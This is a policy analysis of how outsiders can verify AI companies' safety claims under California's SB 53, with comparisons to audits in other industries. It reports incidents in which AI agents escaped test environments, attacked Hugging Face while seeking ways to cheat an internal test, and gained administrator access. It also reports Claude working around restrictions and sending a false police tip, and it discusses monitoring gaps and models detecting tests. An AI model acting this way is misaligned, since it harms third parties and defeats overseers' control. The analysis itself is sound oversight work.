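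Reports on individual models can be quite specific. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, covers a coding model. For one biology test, OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols as short-answer questions and had 19 scientists with doctorates take the test for comparison. Every model scored below the scientists' median of 42 percent. On 350 virology questions, however, every model beat the median expert's 22.1 percent.

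OpenAI also disclosed details that another company might have left out. It counts a refusal as a correct answer when deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, so a model can't look harmless by declining to answer. It also said that technical problems had kept it from running 6 of the 40 challenges in a public hacking test.

Readers still have to trust the scores. OpenAI has kept one set of biology questions unpublished, which keeps models from learning the answers in training but also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. An auditor could repeat the test without publishing the questions.

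Gryphon Scientific helped OpenAI write that set, and SecureBio supplied the virology questions, but OpenAI ran both tests itself. SB 53 requires a summary of how far "third-party evaluators were involved" but doesn't explain whether writing questions counts. A tally of system cards that mention outsiders would therefore be a poor measure of how much anyone had verified, because it would count a supplier of questions the same as a team with months of access.

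*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes an automated system for scoring such documents. It collects a model's public documentation and has several language models agree on how complete it is, using the EU AI Act's documentation requirements as a baseline. The system needs no help from developers, whereas Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index used information that developers provided. But a completeness score doesn't show whether a test result is real or invented, so a company could raise its score by adding a false sentence on a topic it had previously skipped.

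*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the frameworks themselves and argues that public assessment can help regulators find gaps, investors judge their exposure, and customers see what risks they might inherit from a developer. Both studies date from December 2025, so they describe the documents companies had before SB 53 took effect. The frameworks study also warned that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework, and the first public dispute, two months later, was about that question.

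Outsiders can check one of SB 53's duties without inside access. A company must publish and justify any material change to its framework, so anyone who keeps dated copies can look for changes the company didn't announce. *Silent Revision* (2026) is a study of such changes. This check can catch a company that quietly weakens a promise, but not one that leaves the promise in the text and ignores it.

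### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the AI watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to Nolan, the framework required safeguards to stop models at that level from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. OpenAI's system card described cybersecurity safeguards designed to "impede and disrupt threat actors", but safeguards against people misusing the model don't necessarily help if the model itself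 misbehaves.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" and that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In its system card, OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cybersecurity ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said the model hadn't shown that autonomy in OpenAI's tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But it said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

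Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier and less capable OpenAI model already ranked first in the world on tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion before the release.

OpenAI is making what the frameworks study calls an inability argument, that a safeguard is unnecessary because the model isn't capable enough to need it. This kind of safety claim is common, and it is only as reliable as the test used to support it. OpenAI handled its uncertainty about cybersecurity differently. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold there either, but it applied the High safeguards because it couldn't rule that out.

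The two cases differ somewhat, because the model passed all of OpenAI's warning thresholds for cybersecurity, while OpenAI says it showed no long-range autonomy on the substitute tests. Still, in the same system card OpenAI advertised the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks" and credited it with "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons". A prosecutor would quote both phrases, but neither proves that the model crossed the line for autonomy, since a person may still have to set the goals and check the work.

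Outsiders could read OpenAI's framework and see from public documents that OpenAI treated the model as High and offered its narrower reading in that same model's system card. They couldn't find out whether OpenAI had safeguards it hadn't described, how the model scored on any unpublished autonomy test, or whether anyone on the Safety Advisory Group had doubts. They also couldn't confirm that training the model took more than 10^26 operations, though OpenAI defended its compliance in its reply and didn't argue that the model fell outside the law.

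Dated internal documents would probably be the most useful evidence. They might show that OpenAI's staff read the clause narrowly in 2025, before the model existed, which would make the company's explanation look sincere. Or they might show that staff planned the extra safeguards in January and dropped them to meet a launch date, which would make the explanation look like an excuse. An auditor would routinely ask for such documents, and the attorney general could subpoena them, but the Midas Project could do neither.

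A sincere misreading wouldn't necessarily protect OpenAI, because the good-faith exception doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework. A court would first have to decide what an ambiguous promise requires, and no court has done this under SB 53. OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute by amending the framework and publishing its reasons. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies choose their own safety plans and change them as needed.

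The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. Ten months later, neither the office nor a court has said publicly who was right. An auditor might have flagged the unclear wording before anyone relied on it, but the audit clause that legislators deleted from SB 53 wouldn't have required audits until 2030.

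### Hugging Face told OpenAI about the attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a harder test, because OpenAI says it didn't know what its own models were doing. The California Attorney General's Office later filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which describes hundreds of AI agents attacking Hugging Face over about two and a half days. OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

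OpenAI made the attack public on 21 July, and more details came out in stages. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the models had apparently been looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal test. In August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the models had worked together through message boards. The company also volunteered that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security.

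The victim told the developer about the hack, and the developer then told the public, but SB 53 did little to prompt either disclosure. The state said the hack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). When Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, she said it was unclear whether any of the year's incidents had met the threshold.

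ARI predicted in November 2025 that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It left out victims, who mattered most in the year's biggest case. But a victim can report only an attack it notices. If a company publishes a false score on a biological-weapons test, nobody outside the company has been harmed yet, so there is no victim to report it.

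Even some losses of control have no outside victim. The complaint alleges that swarms of OpenAI's experimental agents also broke into the company's own systems and gained administrator-level access to critical ones. If OpenAI had not disclosed this, no other company would have had logs showing it.

The attack raises questions about the truth of OpenAI's claims as well as about its security. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. If agents attacked another company for more than two days without anyone at OpenAI noticing, that assurance was wrong, at least for those tests, though the people who gave it may well have believed it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The assurance would be much harder to defend if OpenAI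 ignored those signs than if it missed them.

An auditor might have found weak oversight without predicting the attack, by picking a few test runs and asking who had watched them, what alerts those people had received and how they had responded. But a yearly audit could easily have taken place before OpenAI set up the environment that failed. Pho reports that Senator Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. However, the first audits under that bill might not have been complete by July 2026.

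### What the attorney general has done

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in response to the attack. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the investigation began in September, and also notes reports of a widening Federal Trade Commission probe into several developers. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. In its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office added that it was monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law. Cheng (2026) reports in *Rob Bonta* that Bonta also said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

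California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November. In his office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The front page of the complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

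The choice of laws makes sense because SB 53 offers only a capped penalty, while a nuisance case can end in an order to remove the danger. SB 53 could still matter in the lawsuit, because breaking it can count as an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If any of those policies belong to the framework that SB 53 requires, the same facts could support a claim under SB 53.

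OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit singled out one company over a problem that every major laboratory has found. He pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The subpoena dispute may be the most useful part of the case for judging SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to share information.

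OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. But without the details, officials can't tell whether the incidents were all minor or whether several resembled the Hugging Face attack. They also can't compare the incidents with what OpenAI was telling the public at the time.

This should lower expectations for checking safety claims by subpoena alone. A company that resists after a famous attack might also resist a routine request. But OpenAI had good reason to be guarded in an investigation that could end in a major lawsuit. A company might resist less if it were asked for one test file, chosen by lottery, without being accused of anything.

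Private groups have gone to court as well. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed on 12 November with Public Citizen and two other organizations, targets five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, so the groups are suing under the Unfair Competition Law. The incidents they list include an attempt to hack a university library and unauthorized access to an Australian government health database. They cite a news story for each one, so even four organizations with lawyers and a strong interest in the subject started from information available to any newspaper reader.

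### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) is closer to what supporters of disclosure hope for. The company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

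In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam. In October 2026, Fortune quoted the police as calling the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

The Philadelphia police received a strange tip, but Anthropic had the information that explained it. Such a tip looks like any other prank unless someone can match it to a model's logs. Hugging Face could tell it was under attack, but a police department that receives junk messages every day had little reason to investigate. Harms this small and scattered are likely to stay hidden unless the developer searches its own records and publishes what it finds.

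Anthropic searched for incidents and reported results that embarrassed it, which suggests that companies don't always hide bad news. But the report can't show how many incidents the search missed, and its description of the damage as "minimal" is the company's own judgment. The incidents are also far less serious than the catastrophes that SB 53 covers. A false tip to the police doesn't show that Anthropic's published claims about biological weapons, or its summary of catastrophic risk, were untrue.

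*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that companies have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports about internal models. The paper accepts that a developer could understate the risks if no outsider can check. But SB 53 creates a written record, which regulators and others can use if someone later finds that a safety claim was incomplete or misleading. The California lawsuit partly supports this view, since Bonta is now using OpenAI's past assurances against it.

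However, this argument holds only if someone later finds the problem, as Hugging Face did in OpenAI's case. If a company's internal model is more dangerous than the company admits in its reports but hasn't attacked anyone, the problem may never be found.

### Outside review that depends on an invitation

METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its AI agents, and OpenAI then extended the monitoring. The review is probably the year's best evidence for external verification, because reviewers with inside access found weaknesses that readers of OpenAI's published documents could not have confirmed. It also shows that a company may act on such findings without a lawsuit.

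But OpenAI had agreed to the review, and no law required it, so its experience may say little about companies that never invite one.

A dispute over three dismissals that month shows another way reviewers depend on the developer. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

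The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

An outsider can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has the documents that would show it. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, including weaknesses an attacker could use, and an employee can mishandle them while doing useful safety work. But a company could also use a confidentiality rule to punish someone for being too frank.

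Whatever the reason for the firings, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. Evaluators need employees to speak frankly, because an engineer can point them to a problem they wouldn't have thought to look for. SB 53 doesn't clearly protect these conversations. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR.

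METR published a critical report on 22 October, less than two weeks after OpenAI announced the dismissals, which suggests that OpenAI couldn't simply silence its reviewer. But voluntary review still lets the company decide whether the next review happens and which employees take part. The state-assigned evaluators in AB 1 would remove the company's choice over whether a review happens. Protecting the employees who talk to those evaluators would require a separate rule.

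### How to read a year without a penalty

The lack of penalties could mean that companies obeyed the law, which isn't very hard when they write their own frameworks. It could also mean that nobody found the violations, or that the attorney general found some and is still investigating. His office doesn't normally confirm its investigations, and eleven months is a short time for a case that would require a court to interpret a new law.

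A year without a proven violation is weak evidence that companies complied. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that companies broke the law ten times and each violation had the 5 percent chance of detection and proof from the earlier example. The chance that none would be detected and proven is 0.95^10, about 60 percent. With yearly audits, which raised the chance of detection and proof to 35 percent in that example, it falls to 0.65^10, about 1 percent. The same record would therefore be much stronger evidence of compliance in a state that required audits.

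The known cases came to light because a company noticed an attack, a developer published an embarrassing report, or a watchdog compared two public documents, so they aren't a random sample of what happened. None of them began with someone discovering that a company had misreported a test score. This could mean that false scores are rare, but it could also mean that outsiders have no way to find them.

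Random checks would give a much better estimate of how common false claims are. Suppose the attorney general picked 50 published safety claims at random, compared each with the test records, and found none false. If 6 percent of all such claims were false, that result would occur less than 5 percent of the time, so the real share would probably be lower. This assumes that a check always exposes a false claim. If checks exposed only one in five false claims, the same result would be consistent with almost 30 percent of claims being false.

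## What other regulated industries show

Nobody has yet compared a random sample of AI safety claims with the test records. Economists working with an environmental regulator in India did something similar with pollution readings, and found that auditors had falsely reported 29 percent of them as within the legal limit. The factories had chosen and paid those auditors. Four other cases, from social media, hiring, cars and medical software, show how outside checks and lawsuits over false claims have worked.

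### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state's pollution board. Auditors need technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm can audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the board can remove an auditor who files inaccurate reports. But the board hardly looked at the reports, because its officials didn't believe them. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

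In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years. They left 240 plants under the old system. For the other 233, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the researchers also paid more to auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers'.

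Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles. When the engineers measured the same plants, 59 percent were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, where they would attract little attention. Audit prices were so low that some auditors had probably not taken the readings.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, from roughly 29 percent of readings to 5 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly for the plants under the new rules. This suggests a state can't solve the problem just by finding honest auditors.

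Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the improvement in water pollution. Part of that difference comes from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The dirtiest plants made the cuts, and they faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half. Accurate reports seem to have changed behavior only where plants expected the board to act on them.

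Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. A state that copied only one change, such as random assignment, shouldn't expect the same 80 percent. Illinois's audit law includes none of the four changes, and the central idea of California's AB 1 is state assignment of evaluators, which covers one.

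Pollution is also much easier to check than AI safety. It is measured in standard units against a legal limit, and a second engineer can repeat the measurement ten days later. An AI evaluator could similarly rerun a biology test, but no instrument can measure whether a safety committee used good judgment. Assigning auditors at random is also easier with 42 audit firms, the number Gujarat had in the first year, than with a handful of AI evaluators. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the same auditor for more than a year when a client's business takes a long time to learn.

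Officials in Illinois could still use one simple test from this case, the price of the audit. If a firm offered to audit a frontier developer for $100,000, a third of Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate, the state would have good reason to ask what the audit left out.

### Facebook's outside assessors

In 2011, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises. Among other things, it alleged that Facebook had falsely told users it certified the security of apps in its "Verified Apps" program. Because this was a first offense, the FTC obtained an order banning further misrepresentations about privacy, with no fine. The order, which became final in 2012, also required Facebook to hire an outside assessor to examine its privacy program every two years for 20 years. The FTC therefore responded to the alleged false claims by adding outside checks to the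 threat of penalties.

Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy controls. In 2014, a personality quiz app on Facebook collected data from roughly 270,000 people who installed it and from tens of millions of their friends. Its developer passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. The Guardian reported the transfer in December 2015, yet PwC's assessment for the two years to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that users' privacy was protected. Most of the public learned about the misuse in March 2018, from journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee.

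PwC had examined a statement by Facebook's management about controls that Facebook had designed. The problem was in Facebook's rules, which at the time of the quiz let apps collect data about a user's friends. An assessor who checked only whether Facebook followed those rules could have found nothing wrong with most of the collection. An auditor of a frontier AI framework could pass a company in the same way, by confirming that a weak safeguard works as the company describes it.

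The case also shows that government approval of an auditor doesn't guarantee that the audit will catch problems. The 2012 order required the FTC to approve the assessor Facebook chose, but the assessments still missed the problem. California will approve verification organizations in a similar way under SB 813.

In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its revenue for the previous year, to settle charges that it had violated the order. The FTC could seek that much only because the order already existed. The settlement also brought a new order, under which the assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests, and can't rely mainly on what Facebook's managers assert. The FTC can remove the assessor, and Facebook may not mislead them. So the FTC kept outside assessment after it had failed, and tried to make assessors harder to deceive.

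On the same day, the Securities and Exchange Commission announced a separate $100 million penalty. For two years, Facebook had warned investors that someone might misuse its data, although it already knew this had happened. A developer would be taking a similar risk under SB 53 if it wrote "our models could escape a test environment" after one had already escaped.

PwC's job was harder than an AI auditor's would be in one respect, because the misused data had left Facebook and PwC couldn't search Cambridge Analytica's computers. Most of the evidence behind an AI safety claim stays with the developer, where an auditor with good access can find it.

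### Bias audits in New York City

New York City has the closest thing to a track record for mandatory audits of AI. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates or choose whom to promote. Since July 2023, these employers have had to get a yearly bias audit, which the law defines as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", and publish a summary. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each race and sex, then divides each rate by the highest one. A ratio below 0.8 traditionally raises suspicion of discrimination, but the law doesn't set a minimum.

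For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 (about 5 percent) and notices to job seekers from 13 (about 3 percent).

The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it applies only if the tool largely replaces human judgment or outweighs every other factor, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Two companies could use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. The paper uses the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the law required one. SB 53 creates the same difficulty when a developer publishes no transparency report for a new model, because outsiders usually can't tell whether the model is over the computing threshold.

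Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. An employer that publishes a bad ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. *Null Compliance* calculates that ignoring the law for a whole year would cost at most $547,500 in fines, while a discrimination case could cost far more. A frontier developer in Illinois will face a similar choice if it expects damaging findings, since the maximum penalty for skipping its first audit is $1 million.

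By September 2024, only around 25 companies had filed audits and the city had brought no enforcement actions, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Even so, some employers had stopped using AI hiring tools.

The New York State Comptroller then examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

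The department relied on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, three-quarters of their calls never reached the department. Officials also didn't consult the city's technology office when deciding whether an employer had broken the law. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department's paperwork was incomplete.

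The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the FTC. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect more aggressive and sophisticated enforcement under him, with more money and staff.

A state would find it much easier to keep track of a few frontier developers than New York City has with thousands of employers. AI developers also own their models, while most employers rent hiring software from a vendor, so the employers' auditors often can't see how the software works or what data it was trained on. But Illinois could easily repeat the city's mistake of collecting technical reports without hiring people who can understand them. Its attorney general will receive only a redacted copy of each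 audit, and no penalty will follow unless someone questions the report.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's emissions fraud is the strongest example for the view that independent researchers and heavy liability make mandatory auditors unnecessary. Starting with the 2009 model year, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected laboratory emissions tests from clues such as the steering wheel's position. The software ran the full pollution controls during the test and weakened them on the road. In September 2015, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) alleged that about 482,000 cars had this software and emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had obtained the agency's approval for every model by claiming that the cars met the limit.

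The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, discovered the problem largely by accident. It hired researchers at West Virginia University, for less than $100,000, to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads, expecting them to be cleaner than European ones. The two Volkswagens among them emitted between 5 and 35 times the limit on the road, although they passed in a California state laboratory.

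After the researchers published their results in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. California's air regulator tested them again and found that they still polluted too much. The state and the EPA then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models without an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. The regulators' power to block sales seems to have done more to get Volkswagen to admit the deception than the threat of a fine.

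Liability hadn't deterred the fraud. The maximum penalty was $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the cars in the EPA's notice, but Volkswagen cheated for years, presumably because it didn't expect anyone to measure its cars' emissions on the road. After the fraud was discovered, liability led Volkswagen to agree to a settlement of up to $14.7 billion in 2016, most of it to buy back or repair cars and compensate their owners. In January 2017, it agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, plead guilty to three felonies, including importing cars by means of false statements, and accept an independent monitor for three years.

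A few days after it exposed Volkswagen, the EPA also told carmakers that it would start testing cars in ways they couldn't predict. In January 2017, it announced that these tests had uncovered undisclosed software in about 104,000 Fiat Chrysler vehicles. Fiat Chrysler had sold those vehicles under the same penalties that applied to Volkswagen.

Volkswagen's potential penalty was so large because the law set a fine for each car. Under SB 53, which sets penalties per violation, a false system card for a model with a hundred million users could be a single violation with a maximum penalty of $1 million.

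The road tests worked because anyone could rent the car and compare its exhaust with a legal limit. Outsiders can similarly test a released AI model if the developer claims that a filter blocks requests for help with weapons. They can't check a score from a half-trained version, or test a model that the company uses only internally. Volkswagen also had to build its deception into every car, where an engineer could eventually find it, while a false test score leaves no trace in the product.

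A language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and behave differently, as Volkswagen's software did, but without anyone having programmed it to. A developer's test results could therefore mislead people in roughly the way Volkswagen's did, even if the developer reports them honestly.

### Accuracy claims for medical AI in Texas

In September 2024, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI software summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the software. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, claiming in effect that the software almost never made up something dangerous. Paxton's office investigated and alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing.

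Texas used its ordinary consumer protection law and needed neither a special AI statute nor a mandatory audit. It didn't allege that any patient had been hurt. No existing case comes much closer to an attorney general suing over an AI safety claim only because it was misleading.

The claim was vulnerable because it was precise. Even if Pieces had checked a random sample of summaries and found no severe errors, it would have needed a sample of about 300,000 to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. An investigator could therefore learn a lot by asking how many summaries the company had checked. The state would have had a much harder case if Pieces had only called its software "highly accurate".

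Pieces paid no penalty. For five years, if it advertises a figure for its software's accuracy, it must either explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor to measure the software's performance and keep its advertising consistent with the results. It must also warn customers about known or reasonably foreseeable harmful uses. These terms should make its future claims more honest, but a settlement without a fine gives other companies little reason to check their claims before a prosecutor investigates.

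The settlement also didn't establish whether the advertised rate was false, since no court decided the question, nor does it show how many similar claims no one has investigated. And hospital staff could find errors in Pieces' summaries by comparing them with patients' charts, but a frontier developer's customers can't check a claim about biological weapons that way.

### Where the cases agree and conflict

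The table compares how each problem came to light and what happened next.

| Case | Who chose the outside checker | How the problem came to light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | Researchers had engineers repeat the measurements | The board made little use of the audits |
| Gujarat, new system | The researchers, at random | Engineers rechecked 20 percent of readings | About 80 percent fewer false reports of compliance |
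| Facebook | Facebook, with FTC approval | Journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee | $5 billion penalty and a stricter assessment |
| New York City | The employer | The state comptroller reviewed the city's work | The city promised better enforcement |
| Volkswagen | Nobody, until the monitor in 2017 | University researchers tested cars on the road | $4.3 billion in penalties and a settlement of up to $14.7 billion |
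| Pieces Technologies | Nobody | The attorney general investigated | New disclosure duties and no penalty |

No auditor chosen by the company exposed the main problem in any of these cases. That is some evidence against relying on such auditors, but these are famous failures, so they leave out problems that an auditor quietly got a client to fix.

Enforcers who caught a false claim also tended to want someone other than the company to check later claims. The FTC ordered assessments of Facebook, the Justice Department required a monitor at Volkswagen, and Texas offered Pieces an auditor as one way to comply. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could end similarly, since the state is asking a judge to order changes in how the company works. If it does, OpenAI would be subject to a mandatory outside check as a result of litigation after an incident, but its competitors would still have none.

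The Volkswagen and Pieces cases suggest that a state can manage without mandatory auditors, but Gujarat suggests that it can't. The difference is probably in who could test the claim. Researchers could measure a car's emissions on a public road, and an investigator could ask how Pieces had calculated a published number, but only someone with access to the plant could measure a particular boiler's pollution. Claims about the safeguards on a released AI model look more like Volkswagen's in this respect, while claims about internal tests look more like those in Gujarat.

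These cases also differ in how well penalties worked. The risk of $18 billion in penalties didn't stop Volkswagen from cheating on emissions tests, but polluting plants in Gujarat cut their emissions once their auditors began reporting accurately to a board that could cut off their electricity. This fits the deterrence model, in which a large penalty does little when a company thinks detection is very unlikely. New York City had audit requirements and penalties on paper, but neither had much effect while officials weren't looking for violations.

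Paying auditors from a central fund may not be enough, because the Gujarat experiment also included surprise checks on the auditors. A regulator approved Facebook's assessor, but the public record doesn't show that anyone repeated its work.

### Who could check the AI companies

Demand for AI evaluators rose quickly after the hacking incidents of summer 2026. The heads of the leading AI companies promised to let independent evaluators examine their models, and nearly 30 countries supported a joint call for independent evaluation, as Johnson reported in October. The same few hundred specialists may soon have to staff voluntary reviews, Illinois's audits and California's verification organizations.

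Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan told Johnson that evaluators say they "have to be careful" because they want the companies to invite them back. She asked what they were leaving out of their reports to keep their access and contracts. Her account is secondhand and she named no one, but Gujarat's auditors had much the same reason to please their clients.

An AI evaluator can face this pressure even if it takes no money from the companies it evaluates. METR says it accepts no funding from frontier laboratories (Curi 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). It still needs their permission to see unreleased models and internal records, and a company can punish a harsh report by not inviting METR back. A central fund would therefore solve only part of the problem for AI. The state would also have to guarantee access, as it would have to if it assigned the evaluators.

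Evaluators have proposed their own rules. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, says AI companies shouldn't own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment that depends on the findings. It also recommends that each company use several evaluators and let them disagree publicly, which would make it harder for the company to rely on one friendly evaluator.

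The forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) considers it full of loopholes. The AEF-1 checklist includes a question about whether anyone on the evaluation team also works for the AI company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. He cites an assessment of Anthropic before its stock market listing, in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

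Ownership can also create conflicts of interest. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't forbid the arrangement. He also notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

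In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced money and staff moving between AI companies, evaluators and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of AI safety research. He argued that the public wouldn't trust an oil industry inspector with similar ties. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives also consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

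None of this shows that an evaluator softened a finding, and METR's October report on OpenAI's monitoring was openly critical. But Gujarat's audit reports also looked normal until someone repeated the measurements, so the lack of a known scandal in AI evaluation is only mildly reassuring.

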